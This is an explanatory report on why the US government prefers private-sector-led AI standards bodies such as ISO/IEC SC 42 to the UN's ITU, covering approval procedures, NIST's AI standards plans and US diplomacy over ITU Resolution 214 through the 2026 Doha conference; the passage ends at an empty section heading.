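# The United States government's preference for private-sector-led AI standards over UN bodies

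## How international AI standards are made, and what "private-sector-led" means

The United States government wants companies and technical experts to write the technical standards for artificial intelligence (AI), mostly in voluntary bodies where government agencies take part as ordinary members. It opposes moving that work to United Nations agencies, especially the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). Both the Biden and the Trump administrations have held this view. A second, independent position often appears alongside it, that no UN body should govern AI at all. The government has stated this second position in those terms only since 2025, and it concerns treaties, norms and institutions more than technical documents.

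Most international work on voluntary AI standards takes place in SC 42, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two Geneva-based organisations outside the UN system. Their members are national standards bodies, one for each country. The American member of ISO is the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit organisation. ITU-T, the standardization arm of the ITU, is part of the UN system, and governments disagree about how far AI falls within its mandate.

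### Standards, regulations and governance

A technical standard is an agreed document of definitions, requirements or test methods. Federal agencies use a longer definition from *Circular No. A-119, Revised*, issued by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. The definition covers definitions of terms, measurements of quality, test methods, sampling procedures and management system practices, so a procedure for measuring a model's error rate can be a standard. It excludes professional standards of personal conduct and institutional codes of ethics, so a company's published AI principles are not a standard in this sense.

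ISO/IEC 42001, for example, is a management-system standard from SC 42, published in 2023. It lists what an organisation that builds or uses AI should have in place, such as an AI policy, clear responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits. An outside auditor can certify that the organisation has them. The standard does not ban any use of AI or set penalties. A regulation differs because a public authority issues it and can punish breaches. AI governance includes both standards and regulations, along with the other rules, norms and institutions that direct how people develop and use AI.

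ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, but a voluntary standard can become hard to avoid. A buyer who writes it into a contract makes it binding on every supplier who wants the business. Regulators can also make a private standard binding by writing it into a rule. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, for example, made UL 4200A, a private standard for products with button batteries, part of a federal rule (Reczek, 2025, *Twenty-Eighth Annual Report on Federal Agency Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards*). The European Union's AI Act keeps such standards optional but rewards their use. If a company follows the European standards recognised under the Act, its high-risk system is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements. A company that doesn't follow them has to prove that its system complies without that presumption.

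Trade law also encourages governments to use international standards. Under the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on technical barriers to trade, governments must generally use them as a basis for their own product rules. A WTO committee has adopted six principles for deciding whether a standard is international, which ISO/IEC (2026) list at the start of their joint rules: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and a development dimension. These principles concern how a standard is developed and do not reserve international status for one organisation's standards. A government could in principle base a regulation on a standard from either SC 42 or ITU-T, so it matters a good deal which of them publishes one first.

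### A test method in SC 42

Suppose an American software company has designed a test that measures how often an AI system changes its answer when a user rewords a question. The company wants the test to become an international standard.

The company cannot send the proposal to SC 42 itself. Under the ISO/IEC rules, a new work item in an existing committee must come from a national body, the committee's secretariat, another committee, an outside organisation with the closest kind of formal link, or the central management of ISO or IEC. So the company starts in the American committee that mirrors SC 42. The InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), which ANSI accredits, runs that committee, and companies, universities and federal agencies can join. If the members agree, the proposal goes to SC 42 as an American one.

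The countries that have signed up as active members of SC 42 then vote, normally over twelve weeks. Two-thirds of those voting must approve, and at least five must also promise experts for the work (four in committees with sixteen or fewer active members). A no vote without a reason is not counted.

A working group drafts the standard. National bodies appoint its experts, but the experts act in a personal capacity and do not represent their countries. An engineer from the company can have the most influence at this stage, since the group works by consensus and the wording is still open. Once the draft is stable, the national bodies comment on it, usually for eight weeks. The committee chair then judges whether there is consensus, which means general agreement without sustained opposition from an important part of the interests concerned. Consensus does not require unanimity, and the rules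 state that sustained opposition is not a veto.

Next comes a twelve-week ballot open to every national body in ISO and IEC. The draft passes if it meets two conditions:

- at least two-thirds of the votes from active members of the committee are in favour;
- no more than one-quarter of all votes are against.

Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count. If 30 active members and 10 other countries vote, the draft passes if at least 20 active members vote for it and no more than 10 of the 40 votes are negative. A draft that needs technical changes after this vote usually goes to a final six-week ballot with the same thresholds.

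Each country has one vote, whatever the size of its AI industry. At least in the American case, the decision on how to cast it is made in private. ISO says each national vote is based on comments from stakeholders in that country.

### The same test method in ITU-T

The ITU has 194 member states and, according to eTrade for all's *New global agreements on AI, metaverse and sustainability*, more than 1,000 member companies, universities and other organisations. If the American company is a full member of ITU-T (a "Sector Member"), it can bring its test directly to a study group, the ITU's equivalent of a technical committee, without going through the State Department or any national committee. The study group can approve only texts on its listed study topics, called Questions, so the company may first have to get a Question added that covers AI testing. The finished standard is called a Recommendation.

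ITU (2024) sets out how a study group chooses between two approval procedures. Texts with policy or regulatory implications, or whose scope is in doubt, normally take the traditional procedure. Other texts take the alternative one. The states and companies at the meeting can change the choice by consensus, and if they cannot agree, the rules for voting by member states apply. How a text on AI is classified therefore matters a lot. A method for counting inconsistent answers looks technical, but a government that plans to license AI systems based on the result might well argue that it has regulatory implications.

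The alternative procedure can be quick. Once the study group consents to a draft, a four-week "last call" begins, during which any member state or Sector Member may object. If nobody reports more than typing errors, the draft becomes a Recommendation without a vote. If there are objections, experts try to resolve them, and the text goes either to a further three-week review or to a study group meeting. Under the rules in ITU's *Report of the second meeting of the Telecommunication Standardization Advisory Group* (2023), the meeting's decision should be unopposed, but the text still passes if no more than one member state present opposes it after the states have consulted their company members. Only states can therefore stop a text at this last stage, though companies can delay it. A state can also declare that a text under revision has policy or regulatory implications, which can move it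 to the traditional procedure. The current edition of these rules dates from January 2024 and, according to ITU (2024), left the procedure unchanged.

In the traditional procedure, only member states decide whether to approve a draft. The director of ITU-T's secretariat asks them whether the study group may consider it for approval. The study group may proceed if at least 70 per cent of the replies are favourable, or if no state replies. At the meeting, a government delegation with doubts can abstain, attach a reservation, or ask for four more weeks to consider its position. A formal objection from any delegation blocks the draft at that meeting, but the study group can try again or refer the dispute to the World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly, ITU-T's four-yearly conference. ITU's *Proceedings of the World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly* (2025) show that these rules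 stayed in force after the 2024 assembly and that only member states can vote at the assembly.

### The legal basis of the American approach

American law on standards grew out of trade policy. The Trade Agreements Act of 1979 forbids federal agencies to engage in standards-related activity that creates unnecessary obstacles to US foreign commerce. According to OMB (2016), the Act also requires agencies to treat imported products no worse than domestic ones, take international standards into account and build on them where appropriate, prefer performance requirements to design requirements, and give foreign suppliers equal access to testing and certification.

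The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 deals more directly with who writes standards. Section 12(d) says agencies must use standards from voluntary consensus bodies to carry out their policies, unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, coordinates agencies' use of these standards under the act. Congress passed section 12(d) to put an existing policy, OMB's Circular A-119, into law, as OMB (1998) explained when it revised the circular.

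The 2016 version of the circular gives the working definitions. A voluntary consensus body has five features: openness to interested parties, balance so that no single interest dominates, due process, an appeals process, and consensus, meaning general but not necessarily unanimous agreement. By contrast, a "government-unique standard" is one the government develops for its own use. An agency that uses one instead of an available voluntary standard has to report why. OMB also encourages agencies to join standards bodies and vote in them on equal terms with other members, so American policy has always included a role for government.

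Agencies seem to follow the rule, at least on paper. Reczek counted 83 government-unique standards in use in place of voluntary ones in fiscal year 2024, leaving out the Defense Department and NASA, which report separately. One of the two new ones concerned labels on button battery packages. The Consumer Product Safety Commission found that none of more than a dozen existing standards met Congress's labelling requirements. But the total is less impressive than it looks, because agencies don't have to report their own standards when no similar voluntary ones exist. That exception could cover a lot in a young field such as AI.

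These texts express a preference for privately developed standards over the government's own. A preference for ISO over the ITU requires a further argument that an intergovernmental study group is less open or less balanced than SC 42. That argument may be right, but it does not follow from a duty to avoid government-unique standards.

### Three labels and four hard cases

"Private-sector-led" is the American term for a system in which companies and other non-government experts propose and draft standards and government is one participant. The government's July 2024 roadmap for carrying out the White House's 2023 *U.S. Government National Standards Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technologies* describes this as "a decentralized, bottom up, sector-based approach led by the private sector". "Multistakeholder" means that companies, technical experts, civil society and governments decide together.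 The usual example is the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the core standards of the internet. The German Marshall Fund's *What Is at Stake in the Upcoming ITU Secretary General Election* contrasts it with the ITU. "Intergovernmental" means that states decide, usually with one vote each.

"Private-sector-led" is a fair description of how the United States participates in ISO, but a less accurate one of ISO as a whole. China's member of ISO is the Standardization Administration of China, a government agency, so a state casts the Chinese vote in SC 42 just as it would in the ITU. ISO and IEC rules ask every national body to take account of all domestic interests, but they allow a ministry to be the member.

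The ITU is a UN agency, but companies can propose and help draft its standards, and under the alternative procedure a text can pass without any government acting. These companies may not be independent of governments, however. The German Marshall Fund describes how Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, presented the ITU with a plan, also backed by China, to redesign the internet's basic protocols. Two study groups rejected it in December 2020.

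NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 is another hard case. It is a voluntary guide that a government agency wrote with public consultation. It is hardly a government-unique standard, since NIST also meant it for companies, but it did not come from a consensus body either. In spring 2024 NIST said one of its aims was to get the framework into international standards, and it had already published a table matching the framework to ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on AI risk management. Here the government drafts the text first, and voluntary standards bodies can choose to take it up later.

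European practice also mixes public and private roles. The European Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, to write the standards that support the AI Act. Experts, many of them from companies, draft the standards, but the Commission chose the subjects and set the timetable. The standards gain their legal effect only when the Commission publishes references to them. Whether this process counts as private-sector-led depends on whether the term refers to who drafts the standards or who commissions them.

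The two routes differ in degree, and more at some stages than at others. A company can propose work more directly in ITU-T than in SC 42, where it usually has to persuade a national committee first. Drafting differs modestly. In SC 42, individual experts who formally represent nobody write the text, while ITU-T study groups work from the contributions of member states and member companies. Voting differs much more. ISO votes belong to national bodies, of which the American one is private, and no single country can block a standard. In the ITU's traditional procedure, only governments' positions count, and one government can hold up a text that everyone else wants. The United States has that power too, which means it prefers the forum in which its own government has less formal control over the result.

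## The 2023 strategy and the 2024 NIST plan: what government does when industry leads

Although industry leads the development of standards, federal agencies pay for research, send experts to committees, lobby other governments and sometimes write first drafts of standards. The Biden administration described this work in two main documents, a May 2023 White House strategy for advanced technologies in general and a July 2024 NIST plan for AI. The Trump administration has kept the basic approach but changed some of the institutions.

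### The 2023 strategy and its roadmap

The White House's *United States Government National Standards Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technology* (2023) was partly a response to China. The administration accused China of pushing proposals regardless of technical merit and of steering work towards the standards bodies where it had most influence. The White House wanted to strengthen the private-sector-led system "rather than abandon it, as many autocratic nations would like to see". The strategy lists AI among eight priority technologies.

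The strategy's four objectives are investment, participation, workforce, and "integrity and inclusivity". Investment means paying for the research that standards later draw on. The White House also wanted research grants to cover time spent on standards committees, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) was already changing its rules to allow this.

The government itself had created some of the obstacles to participation. American export controls can apply to technical information that engineers share at a standards meeting, so in 2022 the Commerce Department revised a rule to permit the release of certain technology and software in standards work. The White House also promised to look at visa delays for people attending priority meetings in the United States.

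The workforce objective responded to a shortage of Americans in the committees. NIST examined selected committees in 2019 and found that American organisations led participation in the IEEE, an engineers' association that writes standards, but lagged far behind in ITU-T. In ISO, Americans held 10 per cent fewer leadership positions in 2021 than in 2016. The White House proposed training, university courses and a Standards Center of Excellence run by organisations outside the federal government. For the fourth objective, it planned to coordinate more closely with allies and train experts from emerging economies, partly through the US Agency for International Development (USAID).

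Two commitments in the 2023 strategy are harder to reconcile with the "private-sector-led" label. The White House said the government was "uniquely suited to lead" standards work on national security, such as priority access to communications for emergency services. That exception could become large in AI, where NIST now coordinates tests of models for cyber, chemical and biological risks. Despite its preference for private bodies, the White House also promised to keep contributing to the ITU, a UN agency, and to expand government leadership there.

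The July 2024 roadmap turned the objectives into work for federal departments and does not cover what companies should do. In the short term, the White House told departments to look for chances to do more early research and committee work, track their grants for standards education, and review their technology agreements with other countries. Longer-term aims include steady funding for early research and rewards for agencies that take part in standards work. Most of this is coordination, and none of it gives the government control over a standard's content.

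### The NIST plan for AI

NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) applies the same approach to AI. It began with President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI (Executive Order 14110), which told the Commerce Department to plan how the country would promote and develop AI standards abroad. NIST collected more than 65 comments before writing a draft and another 57 on the draft.

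NIST wanted AI standards to rest on sound science and to come from an open, consensus-based process. It preferred performance-based standards, which specify a result and let the user choose the method. It also wanted standards to respond to "societal considerations", and suggested international human rights agreements as a starting point for deciding which considerations to include. The plan cites the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights with approval, which is some evidence that preferring private standards bodies did not then mean objecting to UN norms in general.

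NIST sorted possible topics into three groups, according to how much people needed a standard and how far the science had got:

- **Urgent and ready:** terminology, for example. SC 42 already had a vocabulary standard, but newer terms such as "red-teaming" (attacking a model to find its faults) needed clearer shared meanings.
- **Needed, but not yet mature:** the energy use of AI models. Researchers had explored ways to measure it, but there was no standard approach.
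- **Needed, but dependent on basic research:** explainability. There are many techniques for showing how an AI system reached a decision, but little evidence about which ones are useful for what purpose.

The grouping is a matter of judgement. For instance, NIST put testing methods in the urgent group, although it thought that red-teaming and some other kinds of test might need more study first. NIST's slides from March 2026, *The International AI Standards Landscape*, use the same three groups. NIST sorts the topics because timing matters. A committee that moves before the science is ready may standardise a bad method, but if it waits too long, the leading companies may have built their products around their own methods and have little reason to change.

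The recommended actions fall under three headings: do more standards work, help a wider range of people take part, and persuade other countries to use the same kind of process. Many are for companies and universities as well as government. Within government, NIST, the Department of Homeland Security and the Food and Drug Administration should put staff and money into priority projects, and the NSF should encourage joint research with other countries. The State Department should work with NIST on translations and with Commerce on getting shared principles into diplomatic texts.

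NIST also reviewed the main standards bodies. By June 2024 SC 42 had published 28 projects and had 33 more in progress, but only seven of the 61 dealt mainly with measurement. None covered how to monitor the effects on society of AI systems already in use. NIST noted that outsiders, including Americans, sometimes have limited access to the European bodies, CEN and CENELEC.

NIST's account of the ITU is neutral. It describes ITU-T's AI work as mainly about making telecommunications networks more efficient, but the 26 projects it lists go well beyond that. They include requirements for smart factories and classrooms, for finding surface defects on production lines, and for software that reads printed text. NIST did not object to this list, though a government that wanted to confine the ITU to telecommunications could have objected to much of it.

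### The 2025 edition and NIST's work since

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the same week that a report to the president on the plan's priority actions was due. The plan remained in place, and in April NIST issued a new edition, *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts, 2025), with what the agency calls "minor editorial updates". If that description is right, the new administration had no serious objection to the plan's substance.

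The institutions around the plan changed more. In June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced in its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up inside NIST, would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Although CAISI has "Standards" in its name, NIST's Information Technology Laboratory coordinates the government's work on AI standards. CAISI focuses more on evaluating AI models, including foreign ones, and on agreements that let it test American models before release.

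NIST announced its "Zero Drafts" pilot in March 2025. It said people kept telling it that AI standards were needed quickly, and that they needed input from many people who do not usually work on standards. Consulting more people normally takes longer, so NIST does the wide consultation first. It publishes an outline, collects comments from anyone, writes as complete a draft as it can, and then gives that draft to a standards body as a proposal.

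The first full draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), appeared in July 2026 and provides templates for what a developer should publish about a dataset or model. It covers a model's architecture and parameters but not, for example, a separate filter that blocks harmful answers, because NIST thought methods for documenting whole systems were less mature. Comments closed on 16 September. NIST plans to send the final version to the American committee that mirrors SC 42, which can propose it internationally. After that, Amironesei and Dunietz write, NIST will be "just one voice among many". A second draft, on testing, had reached the outline stage by July.

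NIST's Zero Drafts stretch the idea of private-sector leadership further than its AI Risk Management Framework did, because the agency writes them as proposed standards from the start. But the standards committee can rewrite or reject them.

Work on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, follows a similar pattern. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, from February 2026, set out plans to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on security and identity. Identity matters because a shop that receives an order from an agent needs some way to know whose agent it is and what its owner has allowed it to do. Under NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the agency is to find gaps and write voluntary guidelines, while the NSF funds open-source projects. Developers sometimes write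 agent protocols outside formal standards bodies, which may be quick but doesn't guarantee the balance and appeals process that federal policy expects of a voluntary consensus body.

### The case for industry leadership

The argument in these documents, and in industry's comments on them, has roughly four premises:

1. Companies have most of the relevant expertise.
2. Voluntary standards can adapt faster than government rules.
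3. An open process based on consensus produces sounder standards, and more people adopt them.
4. American companies and American security benefit.

Companies and trade associations clearly outnumber civil society groups on NIST's published list of those who commented on the 2024 draft. The list includes OpenAI, Microsoft and Lockheed Martin, as well as Control AI, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, and Conjecture, an AI safety company. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2024) also commented, asking for changes to how NIST engages with stakeholders, among other things.

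#### Expertise

TechNet (2024), a lobby group for technology executives, argued that advanced models cost so much to develop that many of the key people and computers are in private companies. Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, added that practitioners know what is feasible. This seems right for a question such as how to test a large model before release, where officials could hardly write a good standard without the companies' help.

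But companies also have an interest in what the standards require, because their own products will have to meet them. The Future of Life Institute (2024), an AI safety group, raised a similar concern in its reply to NIST's earlier request for information, and asked for outside teams to test powerful models and for standards to keep auditors independent. GovAI's *Response to the RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the Executive Order* asked NIST to encourage developers to publish full safety policies and to describe the most severe risks. Both proposals concern what a standard should contain, and neither requires a UN or government body to write it, though a committee dominated by developers may be less willing to include these measures.

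Some relevant expertise is also outside AI companies. People who work on housing discrimination may know better than a model developer what a lending system should be tested for. In March 2026, EPIC and 17 other civil society groups asked NIST to add civil rights principles to its draft guidance on benchmarks and to encourage tests for particular fields such as housing and lending (EPIC, 2026). SC 42's lack of work on social effects gives this objection some support, although immature science may explain part of the gap.

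NIST would presumably reply that industry leadership leaves room for others. NIST contributes to SC 42's work on red-teaming, for example, and edits a project on how to report AI incidents. But TechNet worried that social considerations would distract from consistent evaluation methods, and wanted international agreements to stick to science. So there is a disagreement about what counts as a technical question. Companies' expertise is a good reason to give them a large part in designing tests, but a weaker reason to let them decide which harms to test for.

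#### Speed

NIST argues that voluntary standards can adapt more easily as technology changes. Business Roundtable went further and contrasted the American model with slow "top-down" systems abroad.

But NIST's own plan contains much of the case against the claim that private-sector-led standards work is faster. It calls international consensus standards "typically much slower-moving" than national frameworks, and warns that existing processes may struggle to keep up with AI. The final version describes formal standards work in general as slow, without singling out top-down systems. The approval rules don't show that private bodies are faster either, since final approval of an uncontested text can be quicker in ITU-T than in SC 42. Even the Zero Drafts pilot, which is meant to save time, took 16 months to produce its first full draft.

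Several things could reduce the problem of slow standards development. NIST suggests publishing technical reports and guidelines first, since these take less time, though they reflect weaker consensus. If a Zero Draft settles most disputes in advance, the later committee stages may go faster, but no draft has been through them yet. A company can also stop using an outdated voluntary standard without waiting for a legislature to act. This is a good argument for voluntary standards over regulation, but it doesn't help much in choosing between SC 42 and the ITU, because ITU-T's standards are voluntary too.

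#### Openness and adoption

NIST calls it "well-established" that open, consensus-driven processes work best. This is plausible, because people who helped write a standard have probably checked that they can use it, and are more likely to do so. But the evidence is weaker than "well-established" suggests. NIST concedes that most standards bodies do not track what happens to their standards after publication, and that research on effectiveness mostly looks at individual examples. The one example it cites is the Advanced Encryption Standard, which had an estimated economic impact of $250 billion over 20 years. NIST itself chose that standard through an open competition, so the example supports the case for openness but not for private leadership.

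Private bodies are also less open in practice than in principle. Taking part can require years of staff time, which large technology companies can afford but start-ups often can't. People NIST consulted said that most participants in AI standards bodies come from industry, with few from small firms. They also said that universities and civil society have been poorly represented, and some found the procedures opaque. Many were especially concerned about the absence of low- and middle-income countries. These are impressions, not a count, but they came from many people, and NIST had no obvious reason to exaggerate them.

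NIST recommended several remedies, including translations, cheaper access to paid standards, training, and funding for participants from poorer countries. The Zero Drafts pilot lets anyone comment by email without joining a committee, which probably helps a small charity or a university researcher more than another handbook on standards would. But the open invitation ends when the draft enters the formal process, and influence then depends again on having the time and money to attend. NIST also wanted USAID to help pay for training and support for poorer countries, but USAID stopped running foreign aid programmes in July 2025.

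Moving the work to the ITU would not automatically solve this. Every government would have a seat, but some might still lack AI experts to send, and civil society would gain little. The objection is stronger as a criticism of how private bodies work now than as an argument for replacing them.

#### American advantage

The White House explained in 2023 that a company can gain by proposing technology it already has as a standard. If a standards body adopts the technology, the company can sell into a wider market or earn licence fees from any patents involved. Qualcomm, the American chip company, provided the proposal behind the 3G mobile standards in the 1990s. TechNet argued on security grounds that hostile nations may set the rules if America doesn't lead.

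The difficulty is that other countries have to accept the resulting standards. NIST's 2024 plan said that users need to see a standard as neutral and not favouring particular nations, but by 2026 NIST was describing its aim as expanding "U.S. AI dominance". A foreign government could reasonably wonder how neutral a system is when Americans recommend it both for its neutrality and for its benefits to America. The White House had said in 2023 that proposals should win on merit, whoever makes them. LTE, the main standard for mobile broadband, is an example, since it began as a proposal from NTT Docomo, a Japanese operator.

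Companies may also not pursue the national interest if left to lead. The White House admitted that American firms sometimes stay out of standards work to protect trade secrets or because the benefits are too far off. These decisions may make sense for each firm but can still leave a committee without Americans. This is the strongest practical reason for the government's role in the system, especially in bodies where governments hold the votes. TechNet also saw a risk in those bodies, and asked officials to consult companies before bringing up standards in government-only meetings.

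## The United States inside the ITU, from the 2022 election to the 2026 conference

Governments hold the deciding votes in the ITU. Its member states meet every four years at a Plenipotentiary Conference to elect its leaders and set its mandate. The United States has put a lot of diplomatic effort into the last two conferences. It won the post of secretary-general in Bucharest in 2022 and helped write a new resolution on AI there. It kept the post at the Doha conference in November 2026, where it also tried to narrow the resolution.

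### The 2022 contest for Secretary-General

The 2022 election in Bucharest had two candidates. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the American, had worked at the ITU since 1994 and ran its development bureau. Rashid Ismailov, the Russian, was a former deputy telecommunications minister and a former Huawei executive.

The Biden administration campaigned hard for Bogdan-Martin. According to the German Marshall Fund, Secretary of State Antony Blinken, the head of the Federal Communications Commission and the US ambassador to the UN all made the case for her. The administration also seems to have traded votes with Europe by supporting Tomas Lamanauskas of Lithuania for deputy, a post he won. President Biden and Blinken posted messages of support, which Komaitis and Sherman (2022), in *The ITU election pitted the United States and Russia against each other*, called unprecedented.

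Ismailov's own campaign was deliberately bland, according to The Record's *US candidate defeats Russian rival to head UN tech agency* (2022), but Russia's position was clearer. Russia and China wanted the ITU to have a central role in running the internet, and in June 2021 they jointly defended the right of states to regulate its "national segment". The United States wanted to leave the internet to multistakeholder bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force and ICANN, the non-profit organisation that manages domain names.

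Bogdan-Martin won by 139 votes to 25. ITU (2022) recorded 172 states voting, so eight backed neither candidate. The margin surprised many people. In the previous contested election, in 2006, Mali's candidate beat Germany's by 95 to 60.

It is hard to know how much the vote reflected support for the American view of the internet. The ballot was secret, Russia had invaded Ukraine seven months earlier, and Bogdan-Martin was a respected, long-serving ITU official. A week before the vote, a Russian foreign ministry spokeswoman blamed a Washington-led conspiracy after Romania withdrew visas from 14 members of the Russian delegation. Robert Collett, a former British diplomat, pointed out that Russia had failed to mobilise even the countries that usually vote with it at the UN. That suggests the result owed more to Russia's poor standing than to enthusiasm for multistakeholder governance.

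### Whether the election was about AI standards

A common interpretation is that the election was a fight over who would set AI standards, and this has some merit. The German Marshall Fund connected the contest to China's Standards 2035 plan, which covers AI, and to the large delegations China sends to ITU study groups. Komaitis and Sherman thought standards were one of the most likely ways Russia and China would seek more control.

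But they were worried about control of the internet, and AI hardly came up in the campaign. RCR Wireless News' *Bogdan-Martin elected to lead ITU* quotes Blinken's nomination letter, which praised Bogdan-Martin's work on connecting schools and her understanding of spectrum and interoperable networks. She mentioned AI in a candidate questionnaire, but at the end of a list that began with 5G and 6G. Her three priorities were universal connectivity, closer cooperation within the ITU and a better-run institution.

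Study groups, not the Secretary-General, write ITU's standards, and member states elect a separate director for the standardization bureau. In 2022 they chose Seizo Onoe of Japan, who won with 93 votes, according to ITU, and still held the post after the 2026 elections.

The office has a less direct influence over what the staff work on, which events and partnerships the ITU promotes, and what it asks its members to pay for. In 2025 Bogdan-Martin started a review of the organisation's AI work. According to ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), staff listed more than 100 activities and judged whether to expand, maintain or end each one. The ITU then asked its Council, the 48 states that govern it between conferences, for extra money for AI.

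Bogdan-Martin is American, but as Secretary-General she works for all the member states and has to carry out what they decide, even when the US government disagrees. Under her, the ITU became part of the joint secretariat for two UN General Assembly projects, an International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Trump administration rejects central UN governance of AI.

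### Resolution 214 and the work done under it

The AI resolution probably mattered more for AI than the election did. Three weeks before the Bucharest conference, the United States and Canada submitted a draft, and European states made their own proposal. Delegates merged the texts, and the file list for ITU's *Consolidated proposals for new Resolution on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shows that they revised the result six times between 1 and 6 October. The conference adopted the final text as Resolution 214.

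*Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/ICTs* (2022), a draft by Canada and the United States, gave the ITU two main jobs, studying how AI could make telecommunications more efficient and spreading the network access that people need to use AI. The draft also stated that the ITU's AI work should "remain within the mandate and core competencies of the Union". It listed other organisations already working on AI, including the OECD, UNESCO and the joint committee of ISO and IEC to which SC 42 belongs.

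American business helps explain why the government proposed a resolution at all. The United States Council for International Business (USCIB) had been wary of any ITU programme on AI because badly scoped policies could stifle innovation. But many member states were keen on the subject, so USCIB backed an approach tied to telecommunications and thanked US officials for arguing for it. If a resolution was coming anyway, the government had reason to propose one with those limits written in.

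Those limits can be read broadly because the draft refers throughout to "telecommunications/ICTs" (information and communication technologies). Nearly all AI runs on computers and networks, so a government that wants the ITU to do more can argue that almost any use of AI falls within the ITU's core competencies.

By March 2026 the ITU counted more than 470 AI standards and related publications, including drafts. Much of the work is about telecommunications, such as managing 5G networks or predicting the quality of a voice call. Other projects extend beyond telecommunications, including one on the environmental impact of AI systems and another on robots and other AI with a physical body. A study group on security is also working on identity management for AI agents, as is NIST.

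The ITU does a lot besides standards. Since 2017 it has run AI for Good, a platform for finding practical uses of AI. More than 11,000 people took part in the 2025 summit and the UN meeting held with it. The ITU is also working with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization on an AI advice service for small farmers in Lesotho. In October 2025 it launched a course called "AI governance in practice", which covers ethics, cybersecurity and legal frameworks. People from 33 countries attended the first session, and participants draw up five-year plans for governing AI.

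The course has little to do with making telephone networks efficient, but it rests on more than Resolution 214. The ITU also cites resolutions from its 2024 standardization assembly, its 2025 development conference and the UN General Assembly as mandates for its AI work. A state that wanted to stop part of this work would probably have to deal with several of these resolutions.

### Doha, November 2026

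Bogdan-Martin ran unopposed for a second term. She received 164 of the 173 votes cast, according to Gulf Times' *ITU Secretary-General reelected for second term* (2026), and will serve until the end of 2030. She received more votes than in 2022, but the totals are not comparable because states that disliked American policy had no other candidate to vote for this time.

The United States also won seats in the other elections, on the Council and on the board that settles disputes over radio frequencies, as Alexander (2026) reports in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*. China won seats on both and Russia on neither. Alexander, a former US official who managed the end of American oversight of ICANN, thinks that open battles over internet governance are fading and that Europe and the Trump administration cooperate well in the ITU. This may be a little optimistic, because CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year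 Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* describes proposals to the same conference on internet identifiers and domain name security, and others to reopen a telecommunications treaty that had divided governments in 2012.

#### No change to the constitution

The United States made its first formal proposal on 9 March 2026, the deadline for amendments to the ITU's constitution and convention. In *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026), it asked for no change to either document. It argued that the existing texts were clear and flexible enough, and that states could change the ITU's policies more efficiently by revising resolutions.

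This position defended the status quo for the founding treaties, but it also directed attention to the resolutions, where the United States wanted substantial changes.

#### The proposal on Resolution 214

Six proposals to revise Resolution 214 reached the conference. Anthony Rutkowski, a consultant who opposes the American one, describes them in CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, published a week before the conference opened. By his account the United States wanted three things:

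- to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence";
- to remove references to concerns that member states share;
- to prohibit ITU work that supports AI governance, regulation and ethics.

Rutkowski calls the other five proposals modest. They came from African states, Arab states, the European regional group, Australia, and a joint group of China, India and Viet Nam. He writes as a critic, but the main elements of the American proposal are specific enough to compare with the 2022 draft.

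The new term came from President Trump, who told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the US government would say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Digital Journal, *Trump rejects international regulation of AI*, 2026). *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) adds that the change applies to US documents, and an executive order followed on 29 September. So American diplomats were probably just using the new official term. It could still cause confusion in an international text, because most specialists use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. A delegate might reasonably ask whether a resolution on super intelligence covered software that balances the load on a mobile network.

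The prohibition matters more because the United States now wanted to exclude whole subjects by name. In 2022 it had asked the ITU to stay within its mandate, which left room to argue about where the mandate ended. Under the prohibition, the ITU would clearly have to drop its governance course and might have to give up its part in the UN panel and dialogue. Most of its technical standards would survive, since a method for predicting call quality, for example, has little to do with governance or ethics. The proposal is therefore more about keeping a UN agency out of AI governance than about who writes technical standards.

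Some of the ITU's work would be hard to classify. A standard for identifying AI agents is a technical document, but a government could use it to decide which agents to allow. The effect of a ban would depend a lot on its wording and who interpreted it.

#### What the conference adopted

The conference closed on 27 November. Gibson (2026) reports in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* that delegates agreed to promote the secure and interoperable use of AI, support international AI standards that make ICTs more efficient and resilient, and help developing countries build skills. Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026) describes the outcome as an expansion of the ITU's AI work.

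Neither outlet mentions a ban on governance, regulation or ethics, and both write "AI" rather than "super intelligence". This is some evidence that the United States did not get everything it wanted. But the emphasis on efficient ICTs is close to the American draft of 2022, and the list of AI priorities omits governance and ethics. A compromise that quietly dropped those subjects would fit the reports equally well.

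The text of the revised resolution would settle the matter, but it is not public. On the closing day, the ITU posted the provisional Final Acts, the official record of what the conference adopted, and restricted access to authorised users. Of the 179 states that attended, 158 signed the Final Acts.

### How wide the ITU's mandate should be

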